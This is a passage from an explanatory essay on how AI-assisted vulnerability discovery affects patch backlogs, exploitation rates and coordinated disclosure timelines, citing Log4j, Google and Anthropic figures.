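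Log4j shows how long the last stage can take. In late 2023, nearly two years after Log4Shell, Veracode, a company that scans software for its customers, examined 38,278 applications that used Log4j. It found that 38 percent used a version with known vulnerabilities. Only 2.8 percent still had Log4Shell. Most of the other vulnerable applications ran Log4j 1.2, which had received no updates since 2015. Companies that pay for scans are probably more careful than average, so the vulnerable share elsewhere may well have been higher. Most users had dealt with Log4Shell, which is encouraging about famous flaws, but few of the thousands of flaws disclosed each month in 2026 will get that much attention.

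As disclosures rise, a company that installs updates no faster than before will have more known flaws waiting to be fixed on its machines. The number waiting is the number disclosed each month in its software multiplied by the average wait in months. Suppose a company's software accounts for 1 percent of the disclosures that Google counted, and the company takes an average of two months to install a fix. It would have had about 100 known flaws waiting at January's rate and about 215 at August's. To get back to 100, it would have to cut the average wait from 60 days to 28.

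### What a published fix gives away

The fix for the C example at the start was a check that rejects any message with a false length. Anyone who reads the check learns which message to send to a machine that lacks it. Attackers have compared old and new versions of programs this way for decades, but it used to take a skilled person some time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working exploits. Open-source projects are especially exposed because the fix appears in their public history, sometimes well before the fixed version is released.

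Google's figures are consistent with this. Greig reports that attackers exploited 141 distinct vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to fast attacks on serious flaws that were already public, and think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches. Their example is a flaw that an AI agent from the company Hacktron found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

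Keeping a flaw quiet until the fix is ready doesn't always prevent this. Attackers were already trying to exploit the PHP flaw four days before the emergency release, so they can't have learned of it from the release. Delaying the release would have left everyone unprotected while the attacks continued. Owners who didn't update their servers afterward remained exposed to a flaw whose details were now public.

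From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, and other flaws after 45, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Its reasons are that models can help write fixes and that other people are increasingly likely to find the same bug. Vendors can negotiate more time for software that is hard to update, and the change doesn't cover findings that no person has reviewed.

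The benefit of a shorter embargo depends on whether maintainers can meet the deadline. With the 20 searchers from the earlier example, cutting a 90-day embargo to 30 days would lower the chance that at least one finds the flaw from 64 percent to about 29 percent. But if the fix isn't ready on day 30, everyone learns of the flaw. PHP's fix would have missed that deadline by 41 days. Anthropic is already holding serious reports more than 90 days old, which it plans to publish after a final 30 days. In *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Zorz (2026) points out that those flaws have already gone unfixed for more than three times the new limit.

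### The long run and the years before it

The case for optimism is that each fix is permanent for everyone who installs it, unless a later change accidentally undoes it, as happened in OpenSSH. An attacker who loses one flaw, meanwhile, has to find another. Mozilla's view that the supply of flaws is finite rests on the same idea. Developers can also add fewer flaws by running the best models on new code before releasing it. Francis deSouza, a Google Cloud executive, expects this to become part of ordinary programming and to make code harder to exploit than ever.

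But deSouza (2026) also warns in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that the transition creates "a critical window of risk", because attackers can use the same abilities while defenders are still fixing existing software. When Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission in October, it acknowledged that Project Glasswing had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough.

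These two positions are compatible, and the length of the interval probably matters more than which side wins in the end. The interval will differ greatly between kinds of software. Firefox has paid engineers and updates itself on most computers, so a fix can reach users within days. EDK II's network package has no designated maintainer, and each server maker has to release a fix before owners can install it. Finding the same number of flaws in both would make Firefox safer fairly quickly, but could leave many servers easier to attack for months or years.
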